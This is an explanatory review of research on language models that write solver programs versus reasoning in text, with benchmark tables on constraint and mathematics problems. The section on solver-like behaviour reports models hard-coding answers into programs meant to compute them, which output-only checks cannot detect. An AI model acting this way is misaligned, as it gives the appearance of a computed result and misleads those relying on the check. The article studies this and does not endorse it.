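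A correct program also needs a rule that if things are light-years apart, the distance between them should be expressed in light-years. The 25 sentences don't include this rule because any reader would take it for granted. A model reasoning in text can use the rule without writing it down, but a Prolog program must include it.

He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when the search is large and the problem leaves little implicit. The grids and the light-years question fit this well. The size of the gap on EntailmentBank is less informative, because GPT-4o had to write Prolog there without an example in the prompt. The lack of an example lowered its score by about 12 points on GSM-Reversed, where little is implicit.

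### Translating calendars, trips and meetings

In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) studied the same question with newer models and problems closer to everyday planning. They posted the study in May 2025 and later revised it to include GPT-5. They used 100 problems from each of four domains: finding a meeting time in several people's calendars, planning a trip through cities with limited direct flights, planning a day of meetings with friends around a city, and Zebra puzzles.

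Four of the six models were reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini and GPT-5), and two were not (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). All have since been superseded. Each model attempted every problem in three ways: directly, by writing ordinary Python, and by writing Python that called the Z3 solver. The prompt showed the format of the answer but no sample program. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times.

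According to the abstract, translating did worse than solving directly in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and domain, but the breakdown in the paper (12 of 16 for the reasoning models and 4 of 8 for the others) adds up to 16. Translation did worst on trip planning. On meeting planning, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 did better with a program than without one. Qwen2.5, the weakest model, also did better when translating, much as CodeLlama did.

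In trip planning, the day of a flight counts towards both cities, a rule that is easy to miss. In the study's sample question, a traveller has seven days and wants four in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn, which makes nine. The stays fit only if they overlap, with Madrid on days 1 to 4, Dublin on days 4 to 6 and Tallinn on days 6 and 7. The prompt shows this only through a sample answer in which one stay ends on the day the next begins. A program that allows one city per day will find no plan. This is probably one reason why translation did badly here, though Amonkar and colleagues did not classify errors by whether they broke this rule.

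Both routes became less accurate as the number of constraints grew. Amonkar and colleagues ranked the problems in each domain by their number of constraints, leaving out calendar scheduling because it was easy throughout. In 10 of the 12 remaining combinations, accuracy with Python was less than half as high on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest. This goes against the usual argument for the solver route, which is that the text to translate grows slowly while the search grows very quickly.

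Most of the errors checked by hand were constraints that the model had included but got wrong. These made up 95 per cent of Qwen3's semantic errors. One program let meetings run from 9 to 16 when the limit was 18. These are silent formulation errors, so giving the model a chance to revise did not remove them.

### When a translator starts solving

The researchers noticed that models often worked out the answer in the reasoning before their programs, although their task was to write a program that would find it. Several of the researchers followed up in November 2026 with a larger study, *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026).

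They illustrate the term with a toy puzzle in which Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. To translate it, a model needs three variables, the conditions Ann < Bob and Cy ≠ 1, and a statement that all three chairs differ. If the model goes on to reason that Ann must be in chair 1, it has started solving the puzzle itself. The definition covers any text that assigns, tests or rules out values of the unknowns, but not restating the question or designing the program.

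Measuring how much of the reasoning is solver-like requires the full reasoning text, which the providers of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini do not release. The study therefore used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The prompts for Python and Z3 told the model to write a program instead of solving the problem in prose. A separate language model, Gemma 4, labelled each paragraph of reasoning as solver-like or not. Its labels matched those of a human, who labelled blind, on 103 of 110 paragraphs. The ratio for each answer is the share of the text in solver-like paragraphs. Another pass compared the program with the reasoning to see whether the program computed its answer or copied it, and scripts checked both answers for correctness.

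Of 2,000 pieces of reasoning, 85 per cent contained solver-like text, which made up 24 per cent of all reasoning tokens. The amount of solver-like text grew with problem size. In meeting planning, it rose from about 3,900 tokens for the smallest third of problems to about 11,000 for the largest third.

Most of this effort was wasted because the program repeated the search. When the reasoning contained solver-like text, the program still computed the answer from scratch in 89 per cent of cases for DeepSeek and 77 per cent for the other two models. When both the reasoning and such a program gave a complete answer, the answers matched exactly 88 per cent of the time.

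About 9 per cent of the programs that ran used something from the model's reasoning. Some fixed part of the answer in advance, and others searched in an order that led straight to the answer the model already had. In 47 programs, the model wrote the answer into the code for the program to print. GPT-OSS wrote 40 of these, all for meeting planning in Python.

When the reasoning reached the correct answer, all 26 hard-coded programs passed the test. When the reasoning was wrong, none of the 19 hard-coded programs gave the right answer, whereas 32 per cent of the programs that ran a search did. A benchmark that checks only the output cannot distinguish a hard-coded answer from a computed one. In the workshop example, a program that prints "20 tables and 20 chairs" would get full marks today but be useless once prices changed.

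The amount of solver-like text in the reasoning had no detectable effect on whether the program was right, but it did depend on the programming language. On meeting planning, solver-like text made up 38 per cent of the reasoning for Python and 18 per cent for Z3. Z3 chooses the order in which to visit friends, but in plain Python the model has to design that search itself and seems to end up carrying it out.

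Warnings in the prompt cut the solver-like share by only about a quarter. The researchers had much more success when they replaced each name, time and place with a label such as Person1 or T1 and supplied the real values only when the program ran. Solver-like tokens fell by 97 per cent, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error. For GPT-OSS on meeting planning in Python, accuracy rose from 66 to 82 per cent. The researchers tried this on only two models and two domains, and it works only where the values can be cleanly separated from the structure of the problem. Production planning often meets that condition, as *MiniOpt* showed by keeping its data in separate files.

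### The choice of solver language

Even with the solver fixed, the language in which a model addresses it matters a good deal. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, compared two ways of reaching CP-SAT, the constraint solver in Google's OR-Tools package. One is a Python library. The other is MiniZinc, a language made for describing constraint problems. Suppose the task is to find the earliest start for a one-hour meeting between 9 and 17 when the hour from 9 to 10 is taken. With the Python library, the core of the program is

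```python
model = cp_model.CpModel()
start = model.NewIntVar(9, 16, "start")
model.Add(start >= 10)
model.Minimize(start)
```

and in MiniZinc it is

```
var 9..16: start;
constraint start >= 10;
solve minimize start;
```

The two are equivalent, and the same solver does the search. In a third condition, Wang and colleagues had the models write the whole algorithm in plain Python. The benchmark has 100 problems and 4,577 instances of different sizes, with a 256-second limit for each. Newer models have replaced all of those tested since the study appeared in May 2026. In each cell, the first figure is the share of instances solved correctly, and the second is the share of returned answers that were right.

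| Language | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 29.1% / 60.9% | 63.4% / 81.2% | 60.6% / 85.6% |
| Python library for CP-SAT | 43.9% / 83.9% | 70.2% / 89.3% | 71.6% / 87.8% |
| MiniZinc for CP-SAT | 30.0% / 88.8% | 52.2% / 92.4% | 54.4% / 92.5% |

Every language model solved 14 to 18 points more with the Python library than with MiniZinc. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models having seen far more Python. MiniZinc also needed a second program to convert the solver's output to the required format, and that program could fail too. But the answers MiniZinc did return were more often right, probably because the language rejects some faulty constraint models before the solver starts. Plain Python had the largest share of confident wrong answers. A user who cannot check the results might therefore prefer MiniZinc, despite its lower total.

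Wang and colleagues also audited wrong answers from the Python library on the twelve problems with the most answers that contradicted the reference formulation. All of them came from mistranslation. In 38 per cent, the model had dropped one or two conditions from a long description. Another 36 per cent came from ambiguity about the output format, which is partly the benchmark's fault. In 16 per cent, the model had matched the problem to a familiar one too early, such as by treating a purchaser who needs to visit only enough markets to buy everything as a travelling salesman who must visit them all. The OPT-Engine tests with added constraints suggested the same tendency.

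### Asking for faster programs

Li and colleagues found that formulations by language models often take longer to solve than an expert's. Wang and colleagues tested asking the model for a fast formulation, using a second prompt that suggested techniques such as tighter bounds, extra constraints to guide the solver, and rules for the order of the search.

For GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy changed by at most 3.6 points. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with the Python library, accuracy fell from 43.9 to 36.5 per cent, and the share of returned answers that were correct fell from 83.9 to 67.8 per cent. The typical speed gain was close to zero. With plain Python and with the Python library, between 40 and 63 per cent of the instances that both versions solved took longer under the second prompt.

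Wang and colleagues call this the heuristic trap. One form of it is easy to reproduce in the workshop problem. If the model adds the limit x ≤ 15 because it believes no good plan makes more than 15 tables, the solver searches fewer plans and returns 15 tables and 25 chairs, worth 1350, with a proof that this is optimal. The proof is valid for the formulation, but the real optimum is 1400. Whether such bounds help depends on the model that writes them. Among programs with an added bound, accuracy rose by 2.8 points for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose bounds were usually provable, and fell by 6.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2.

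In plain Python, models usually failed by replacing a complete search with a quick approximation. In MiniZinc, they added many redundant constraints, which made some instances faster to solve and others slower or wrong. Wang and colleagues advise leaving the search to the solver and checking any speed-up separately. One easy check is to solve a few small instances with and without the added bound and compare the values.

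### The dispute over puzzles that defeat text-only reasoning

None of these studies of solver languages shows how far text alone can go, and the best-known argument about that concerns puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size they could increase. In the Towers of Hanoi, the models began to fail at eight discs, which take 255 moves. In River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which take 11 moves.

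Accuracy on every puzzle fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they were far from their token limit. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt gave them the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a limit on reasoning itself.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution. That is a real fault, but it does not explain the failure on the three-pair puzzle, which has one. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that puzzles with long answers tested the ability to write out moves more than reasoning. Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, so a limit of 64,000 tokens would have left a model fewer than two tokens per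 move. The comment reports that accuracy at 15 discs recovered when models were asked for a program that prints the moves. However, length cannot explain the failures at eight discs, because 255 moves fit easily within the limit.

Small errors explain part of the collapse. Meyerson and colleagues measured an error rate of one in a thousand for single moves. At that rate, a model would solve the puzzle 78 per cent of the time with eight discs, 36 per cent with ten and 2 per cent with twelve. A constant error rate does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve discs but got past move 100 with ten. The earlier mistake and the shorter reasoning look more like the change of method that Chen and colleagues saw in the travelling salesman problem.

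Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, blame the text-only set-up, in which a model may know the procedure but be unable to carry it out. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, tested this explanation by giving three reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts a Python interpreter and a scratchpad. With these tools, the reasoning models did better than their counterparts at every level of difficulty.

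This weakens Shojaee and colleagues' interpretation but not their measurements, since they tested models without tools. If a model fails at the same puzzle size whether or not it has the algorithm, its difficulty is in carrying out the steps, which an interpreter can do for it. But the Towers of Hanoi is a textbook programming exercise, so success on it is weak evidence that a model can solve problems it has to formulate itself.

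### Why the results differ

Studies disagree on whether a solver helps with Zebra puzzles, mostly because they tested models of different ages. GPT-4o solved 28 per cent of the puzzles in text, so a solver could help a great deal. In the November 2026 study of solver-like behaviour, DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked out a complete grid in its reasoning for 98 of 100 puzzles. Scripts could check 97 of these grids, and all 97 were right. The Z3 programs it then wrote solved 94 puzzles, and the other six programs failed to run or printed nothing. The solver could no longer improve on the model's own reasoning for puzzles of this size.

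A solver can still give models an advantage on larger problems. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all since superseded. On three standard logic tests, a solver added less than one percentage point to the accuracy of the strongest models. On new problems that needed 14 to 17 steps of deduction, models kept 76.7 per cent of their accuracy with a solver and 62.2 per cent when reasoning in text. The real gap may be wider, because the researchers discarded any problem on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's, which would remove some of the problems that models get wrong when reasoning in text.

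The prompt also matters. A single example nearly doubled GPT-4o's score with Python on Zebra puzzles in He and Wang's study, while Amonkar and colleagues' 2025 study gave no sample program. An example would probably have improved the results of Amonkar and colleagues' translators, though it is unclear by how much, since a reasoning model may need one less than GPT-4o did.

Differences between languages are about as large as many of the differences between routes. Ordinary Python beat Z3 in 15 of the 24 combinations in that study. A comparison that tests only Z3, MiniZinc or Prolog can therefore make translation look worse than it would with a familiar Python library.

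Finally, the tests differ in how much they leave unstated. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke generated their long deductions in formal logic and then translated them into words, so the text contains every rule a solver needs. The trip-planning and light-years questions each omit a necessary rule, which the reader must supply. Real planning problems often combine unstated rules with a large search. The power-station problem that Xiao and colleagues describe has many plants and hours to schedule, and the question never defines its "reserve requirement". He and Wang's conclusion favours a solver for the large search and reasoning in text for the undefined requirement.

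## Benchmarks run with and without a tool

The most direct way to measure what a tool adds is to test the same model on the same problems with and without it. The OPT-Engine experiments did this for ten classes of optimisation problem. In 2026 several teams ran similar comparisons on other kinds of problem, and their results range from a gain of 52 percentage points to a loss of 14.

### Offering a tool and using one

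In most matched comparisons the model decides for itself whether to call the tool. The difference between its two scores therefore measures the effect of offering the tool, which can differ a good deal from the effect of using it. If the model calls the tool on a share u of the problems,

effect of offering = u × G + (1 − u) × D

where G is the average change on the problems with a call and D the average change on the rest. D need not be zero, because an offer of a tool changes the prompt, often the answer format, and sometimes the length limit. A model that calls the tool on a fifth of the problems and gains 50 points on them, but loses 2 points on the others because of the longer instructions, shows a gain of 8.4 points.

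Comparing the answers where a model called a tool with those where it didn't, within a single run, does not measure G, because models tend to call tools on harder problems. Suppose a model reasoning in text solves 90 per cent of 70 easy problems and 10 per cent of 30 hard ones. It then gets a tool, uses it only on the hard problems and solves 40 per cent of them. Its total rises from 66 to 75. But someone who saw only the second run would find 40 per cent accuracy with the tool and 90 per cent without it, and might conclude that the tool lowers accuracy.

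### Constraint problems with solver-checked answers

In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models problems that ask for an object meeting certain conditions, or for a statement that no such object exists. Typical tasks are to colour a network so that no neighbours share a colour, to group golfers so that no two play together twice, and to split the numbers 1 to 12 into three groups with equal sums. A solver established in advance whether each problem has a solution. To check a model's answer, the system fixes the answer's values in the original formulation and solves it again, so no language model does the marking.

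In the tool condition, models could run Python in a sandbox with Z3 and two packages for SAT solving (deciding whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold). They were limited to eight rounds of calls and 60 seconds per program. Each model attempted every problem once per condition. The study appeared in May 2026, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without the tool, then with it.

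| Model | Easy set (266 problems) | Hard set (329 problems) | Change on hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6 / 91.7 | 66.9 / 80.9 | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3 / 90.2 | 42.6 / 77.5 | +35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2 / 89.8 | 18.5 / 70.5 | +52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 / 91.4 | 51.7 / 72.9 | +21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.6 / 89.5 | 24.9 / 62.3 | +37 |
| Grok 4.20 | 85.0 / 87.2 | 58.1 / 66.6 | +9 |
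| Qwen3.6-Plus | 81.2 / 88.3 | 47.4 / 66.3 | +19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.1 / 82.3 | 35.9 / 59.9 | +24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.7 / 71.8 | 39.5 / 41.3 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.4 / 71.4 | 34.0 / 36.5 | +2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69.2 / 71.4 | 39.5 / 36.5 | −3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.9 / 27.8 | 8.5 / 31.9 | +23 |

Pati and colleagues report a mean gain of 28 points on the hard set for the first six models in the table, which they call the frontier group. That group's average rose from 43.8 to 71.8 per cent. The other six models gained 11 points on average, and the mean gain for all twelve is about 20.

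The hard set contains only problems that at least one of the six frontier models failed. If Pati and colleagues applied this filter to text-only runs, they excluded every problem that all six solved in text. On the excluded problems, a tool could only match the text score or lower it, so the filter would make the tool's gain look larger than on an unfiltered set.

The limit of 16,384 tokens per response also favoured the tool. On the hard set, 128 of Claude Opus 4.7's 329 text-only answers hit the limit, against 4 with the tool, and its number of correct answers rose by 115 with the tool. GPT-5.5 had 45 fewer cut-off answers with the tool and 46 more correct ones. The cut-off answers and the added correct ones may not be on the same problems, but the similar numbers suggest that much of the tool's benefit for these two models came from saving space. The limit did not constrain every model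 equally, as Qwen3.6-Plus averaged almost 52,000 output tokens per problem without the tool.

Pati and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended thinking, the setting that lets the model reason at length before answering, so its 52-point gain from Python is measured against a baseline with very little reasoning. They conclude that tool rounds and reasoning can partly substitute for each other. The tool also cut costs for models that otherwise reasoned at length. GPT-5.5's cost per hard problem fell from 28 to 15 cents and its time from 175 to 91 seconds, while Sonnet's cost rose from 7 to 17 cents.

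Much of the gain came from ordinary programs. On the hard set, loops that loaded no solver made up 60 per cent of Sonnet's Python calls, 54 per cent of Opus's and 47 per cent of GPT-5.5's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro used solvers most, loading them in about 60 and 58 per cent of their calls. The comparison therefore shows what a code interpreter with optional solvers adds, and is less informative about solvers alone.

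### Saying that a solution exists and finding one

On the hard set, Sonnet was right in text about whether a solution exists 72.0 per cent of the time, but gave a fully correct answer only 18.5 per cent of the time. Pati and colleagues call this difference the witness gap and conclude that deciding whether a solution exists is easier than constructing an object that passes the check.

Without Python, Sonnet correctly judged whether a solution exists for 72 per cent of the 329 problems. Calling every problem solvable would have scored 69 per cent, because 228 of them have a solution. Sonnet came close to doing this. It called 220 of the 228 solvable problems solvable but gave valid solutions to only 44, and it recognised only 17 of the 101 unsolvable ones. With Python, it gave valid solutions to 151 and recognised 81 of the unsolvable ones.

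Both improvements matter for planning. A model that always reports that a plan exists is no help to a firm whose orders exceed its capacity. A complete search that finds no plan proves that none exists, whereas a model reasoning in text may have stopped before checking every possibility.

The tool narrowed the gap most where it was widest, from 53 points to 21 for Sonnet and from 51 to 25 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For GPT-5.5, the gap stayed at 12 or 13 points. Even with Python, GPT-5.5 submitted 44 solutions that failed the check. Arithmetic slips are an unlikely cause, because a program can test its own solution before submitting it. Some of these failures are probably silent formulation errors, which such a test would not reveal.

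Some of the lower scores with a tool may come from the marking. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 each solved half of the ten problems about splitting numbers into equal groups when they worked in text, and none with Python, although they correctly reported that all ten had solutions. A short program can solve such problems easily. The reference formulation may fix which group comes first. A person working by hand would probably put the number 1 in the first group, but a search program may label the groups in any order, so a correct grouping could be marked wrong.

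### Why some models lost ground

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, got 120 hard problems right with the tool and 130 without it. Without the tool, it wrote only about 500 tokens per problem and usually answered "unsolvable", so it got 96 of the 101 unsolvable problems right. With Python, it found 48 solutions instead of 34 but recognised only 72 of the unsolvable problems. Its score therefore fell mostly because it lost credit for usually answering "unsolvable", a habit that would be useless in practice.

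GPT-OSS also seems to have had trouble with the tool-call format. The system counted 1,300 Python calls from it on the hard set, but the breakdown by type of program covers only 106, which suggests that most of its calls contained no usable code. It submitted its answer through the required function in 4 of 329 cases, and in the rest the system extracted an answer from the model's final text.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a more serious loss on the easy set, where it solved 29 fewer of the 266 problems with the tool. Almost all of the loss came from problems that ask for a network with given properties, where accuracy fell from 95 to 77 per cent. Accuracy on the other problems stayed at 65 per cent. Nine of the losses came from one type of network problem, for which the model solved all twelve examples in text but only three with the tool.

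A sample network problem shows why models can do well without the tool. It asks for a network of 15 points in which every point has at least five links, no more than four points are all linked to one another, and four colours are enough to keep neighbours different. Splitting the points into groups of seven and eight, and linking each point to every point in the other group, satisfies all three conditions, with at least seven links per point and only two colours. A model that knows this construction can simply write down the answer, whereas programming a search gives it more opportunities to fail. On the hard set, five of the twelve models did worse on network problems when they had the tool, while eleven did better on the other problems, which usually involve numbers or arrangements with few valid answers.

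For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the tool also replaced one kind of failure with others. On the hard set, 135 of its text-only answers hit the length limit, against 11 with the tool. But with the tool it used up all its rounds on 57 problems without giving a valid answer, and another 27 answers were in a form the system could not read. It got only six more answers right than it did without the tool. When it finished without calling the submission function, the answer extracted from its text was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for GPT-5.5.

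### How the tool budget changes the result

The eight-round limit is arbitrary, so Pati and colleagues calculated what the scores would have been with fewer rounds. They reused the recorded runs and counted an answer as correct only if the model had reached it within k rounds. The table shows the results for the frontier group on the hard set.

| Model | Text only | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds |
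|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 41.0 | 63.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 30.4 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 6.1 | 33.7 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 18.2 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9 | 4.9 | 28.0 | 62.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1 | 28.0 | 45.3 | 66.6 |

Halving the budget from eight rounds to four lowers Sonnet's score by 37 points and GPT-5.5's by 18. The group's average gain over text falls from 28 points to about 3, and eight of the twelve models would score lower with four rounds of Python than in text. On this evidence, tests of the same models on the same problems could show either that tools are harmful or that they bring large gains, depending on the budget.

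The calculation probably underestimates scores for short budgets, because the models did not know how many rounds they had and some spent the early ones exploring or checking. A model that knew it had four rounds could skip the exploration, or answer in text when its program was not working. Pati and colleagues therefore treat the figures as lower bounds. Running the models with real limits of two and four rounds would show how far the figures fall below the true scores.

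Few successes came from a single clean call to a solver. In most runs, the model wrote, tested and repaired code over several rounds before submitting an answer.

Other studies set very different limits on tool use. Pati and colleagues note that MathConstruct, an earlier benchmark of mathematical constructions, allows four rounds. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains small models to use an interpreter, allows 96 calls. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) allows 128 calls and limits both conditions, with and without the tool, to 80,000 tokens. It also averages each model's results over eight attempts at every question in each condition, which removes much of the random variation of a single attempt.

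### School and competition mathematics

Large gains disappear on problems that models already solve well in text. *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on three sets of 500 mathematics questions, with and without access to Python and web search. GSM8K is the set of school word problems that He and Wang used, MATH contains competition problems for school students, and Omni-MATH contains olympiad problems. Two of the systems, SearchR1 and Tool-Star, were trained specially to use tools. The table shows the percentage correct in text, then with tools.

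| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.6 / 86.8 | 93.8 / 92.0 | 30.8 / 35.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.0 / 85.0 | 93.6 / 91.4 | 32.2 / 33.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 / 87.4 | 96.8 / 88.0 | 34.8 / 32.0 |
| GPT-4o | 92.6 / 92.2 | 77.4 / 76.6 | 17.4 / 17.4 |
| GPT-5 | 94.8 / 94.0 | 98.4 / 98.8 | 63.8 / 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.2 / 94.8 | 98.6 / 97.8 | 68.4 / 60.0 |
| SearchR1 | 47.6 / 33.4 | 38.0 / 35.2 | 11.4 / 14.8 |
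| Tool-Star | 85.2 / 85.0 | 75.4 / 73.2 | 19.0 / 15.2 |
| Average change | −3.3 | −2.4 | −0.6 |

SearchR1, which was trained for web search, accounts for slightly more than half of the average loss on GSM8K. Without it, the average loss is 1.8 points. The tools worked, since the same systems gained an average of 26 points on factual questions that a web search can answer.

Most of the changes in the table are too small to mean much. With 500 questions, chance alone typically moves the difference between two scores by about 1.4 points when both are near 95 per cent, and by about 3 points when they are near 65 per cent. Qwen3-32B's fall from 96.8 to 88.0 per cent on MATH is far larger than that. GPT-5.4's fall of 8.4 points on Omni-MATH is almost three times the typical movement, but with 24 comparisons in the table, there is roughly a one in eight chance that luck alone would produce at least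 one that extreme.

Li and colleagues explain the weak results by saying that code helps only if the model first turns the problem into a correct procedure. This cannot be the main reason for GPT-5.4's loss, because the model rarely used code. Across all six of the study's question sets, three of which contain factual questions, it made an average of 0.005 Python calls per question, or about 15 calls in 3,000 questions. Even if all of them were on Omni-MATH, they could not account for a net loss of 42 correct answers. The length limit cannot explain the loss either, since it was higher with tools (4,096 tokens) than without (2,048). If the loss is real, it must come mostly from offering the tool, whether through the added instructions, the tags that the prompt required around calls and answers, or some change in how the model reasoned when it had a tool available.

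The study's tool-call format may also explain why GPT-5.4 made so few calls. Li and colleagues had every model write its calls between text tags so that the same system could serve open and commercial models. Commercial models normally call tools through their own structured interfaces, and GPT-5.4 might have used Python more, and perhaps better, through its usual interface. The results therefore apply to tools called through text tags.

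### What the filtering did

To make the test harder, Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B without tools on each set and kept the 500 questions on which it scored worst. This filter cut GSM8K from 1,319 questions to 500, but it removed only 25 of the 525 in Omni-MATH and none of the 500 in MATH.

Even on GSM8K, the filter may not have picked out hard questions. Qwen3-4B scored 55 per cent on the 500 selected questions during screening, but 89.6 per cent on the same questions, still without tools, in the main experiment. On MATH, where the questions did not change, it scored 49 per cent in screening and 93.8 per cent in the main experiment. The main experiment used a language model to judge the answers, while the screening apparently used a stricter automatic match. Qwen3-4B probably gave correct answers to many of the questions that looked hard, but in an unexpected form.

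As a result, the text-only scores leave little room for improvement. GPT-5.4 got 493 of the 500 MATH questions right in text, so no tool could add more than seven. High text-only scores can also make a useful tool look harmful, just as careless review does most damage to good formulations. Let a be text-only accuracy, p the share of wrong answers that the tool corrects, and q the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

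change in accuracy = (1 − a) × p − a × q

Suppose that a tool corrects 50 per cent of a model's wrong answers (p) and spoils 3 per cent of its right ones (q). Sonnet's text-only accuracy on the hard constraint problems is 18.5 per cent, so the tool would add 40 points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MATH is 96.8 per cent, so the tool would subtract 1.3 points. The same p and q can therefore produce a gain on one benchmark and a loss on the other.

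This explains the small losses but does not fully explain Qwen3-32B's. That model had 484 right answers on MATH in text and 440 with tools, so offering tools must have made it lose at least 44 of those 484, or 9 per cent.

### A plug-in tool and its three faults

Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PyraMathBench*, read model output to look for the causes of such losses. They gave two older open models a calculation tool through a simple add-on, with the tool's documentation in the prompt and no special training. On mathematical word problems, Qwen-2.5's score fell from 91.1 to 82.8 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.3 to 66.5, on a scale of 0 to 100 with partial credit for numerical answers within 1 per cent of the right value. Qwen-2.5's loss of 8 points is about as large as Qwen3-32B's on MATH, though Ouyang and colleagues call it slight.

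They found three main causes:

- The model wrote its request in the wrong format, so the tool could not read it. A model that writes 40 × 20 with a textbook multiplication sign gets an error from Python, which expects an asterisk.
- Each exchange with the tool made the text longer, and the model had more trouble following the problem.
- The model called the tool for simple sums it could have done itself, which exposed it to the other two faults for no benefit.

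To address them, Ouyang and colleagues built a more forgiving module called SOLVE. It accepts requests in Python, LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics) or informal notation and converts them. It also estimates the chance that the model would get the calculation right unaided, as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of the calculation, θ the model's ability, and a how sharply the calculation separates strong models from weak ones. If P is above 0.95, the module ignores the request and leaves the calculation to the model. With a = 1, this happens when ability exceeds difficulty by about 3.

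With SOLVE, Qwen-2.5 scored 95.8 and Llama 74.8, both better than in text. Changing how the tool handled requests turned a loss of 8.3 points into a gain of 4.7 for the same model on the same questions. This is good evidence that the plain add-on's losses came from the connection between the model and the tool. It does not show which fault mattered most, because SOLVE changed both how requests were read and how many calls were made. Current models format their calls much more reliably than these two, so misread requests are probably a smaller problem now, though the results for GPT-OSS-120B suggest that they still occur.

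### Benchmarks with no room for a gain

For the strongest models, text-only scores on many well-known tests are now so high that a matched comparison can show only a small gain. On AIME 2025, for example, Wizwand's *Mathematics on AIME Art of Problem Solving 2025 2026 (Score)* (2026), a web page that collects published results, lists GPT-5 at 99.6 per cent with Python and 94.6 per cent without. The test has 30 questions, so the difference is one and a half questions. Python removed more than nine-tenths of the remaining errors, yet the gain looks small beside Sonnet's 52 points on the constraint problems. *AgentMath* lists two other OpenAI models with tools, o3 at 98.4 per cent and o4-mini at 99.5. OpenAI has since replaced all three.

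MathArena tests models on newly released mathematics competitions to avoid old questions that they may have seen in training. According to Pati and colleagues, it found earlier that access to code roughly doubled accuracy at several times the cost. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how its organisers have since extended it to research mathematics. One of its newer sets has 49 problems from recent research papers. LLM Reference (2026), a site that tracks model scores, lists runs with and without tools on this set separately. Its two entries for June 2026 are 91.3 and 90.8 per cent, the higher from Claude Opus 5 at its maximum effort setting. The gap is about a quarter of one problem, even if only one of the runs used tools. A perfect score would add about four problems to the higher result.

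The marking can also cap scores below 100 per cent. On the easy constraint problems, the best models score about 91 per cent with the tool. Some of these problems fix part of the answer in advance as a hint. GPT-5.5 scored 83 per cent on the solvable problems with hints and 98 per cent on those without, although hints should make a problem easier. In one recorded run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to arrange the numbers 0 and 1 so that they differ by 1, with 0 first. It correctly answered 0, 1, but the system rejected the answer because it was not in the layout required for problems with hints. On that problem type, nearly every model scored exactly 67 per cent in text. The room for improvement on the easy set is therefore smaller than the gap between the scores and 100 per cent.

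Matched scores on constraint problems, with and without Python, appear to be available only for models up to spring 2026. Newer models would presumably solve more of the hard set in text, so Python would add less. But Pati and colleagues' generator can produce larger problems, as it did to turn an easy set into a hard one. The frontier group averaged 82 per cent in text on the easy set and 44 per cent on the hard one. The measured gain therefore depends on how large the testers make the problems. A firm deciding whether its model needs a solver would learn most from testing the model with and without one on problems of the size it plans with.

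## Experiments that separate the cost of calling a tool from the gain

A matched comparison measures only the net effect of a tool. It cannot show, for example, why GPT-5.4 did worse on the olympiad problems in TIDE-Bench when it had tools, even though it hardly ever called one. To find out, researchers have to change one part of the set-up at a time.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues made the fullest attempt to separate what a model loses by calling a tool from what it gains in *Are Tools All We Need?*, published in May 2026. They call the accuracy lost through the tool-calling routine itself the "tool-use tax".

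### Four conditions, from text to calculator

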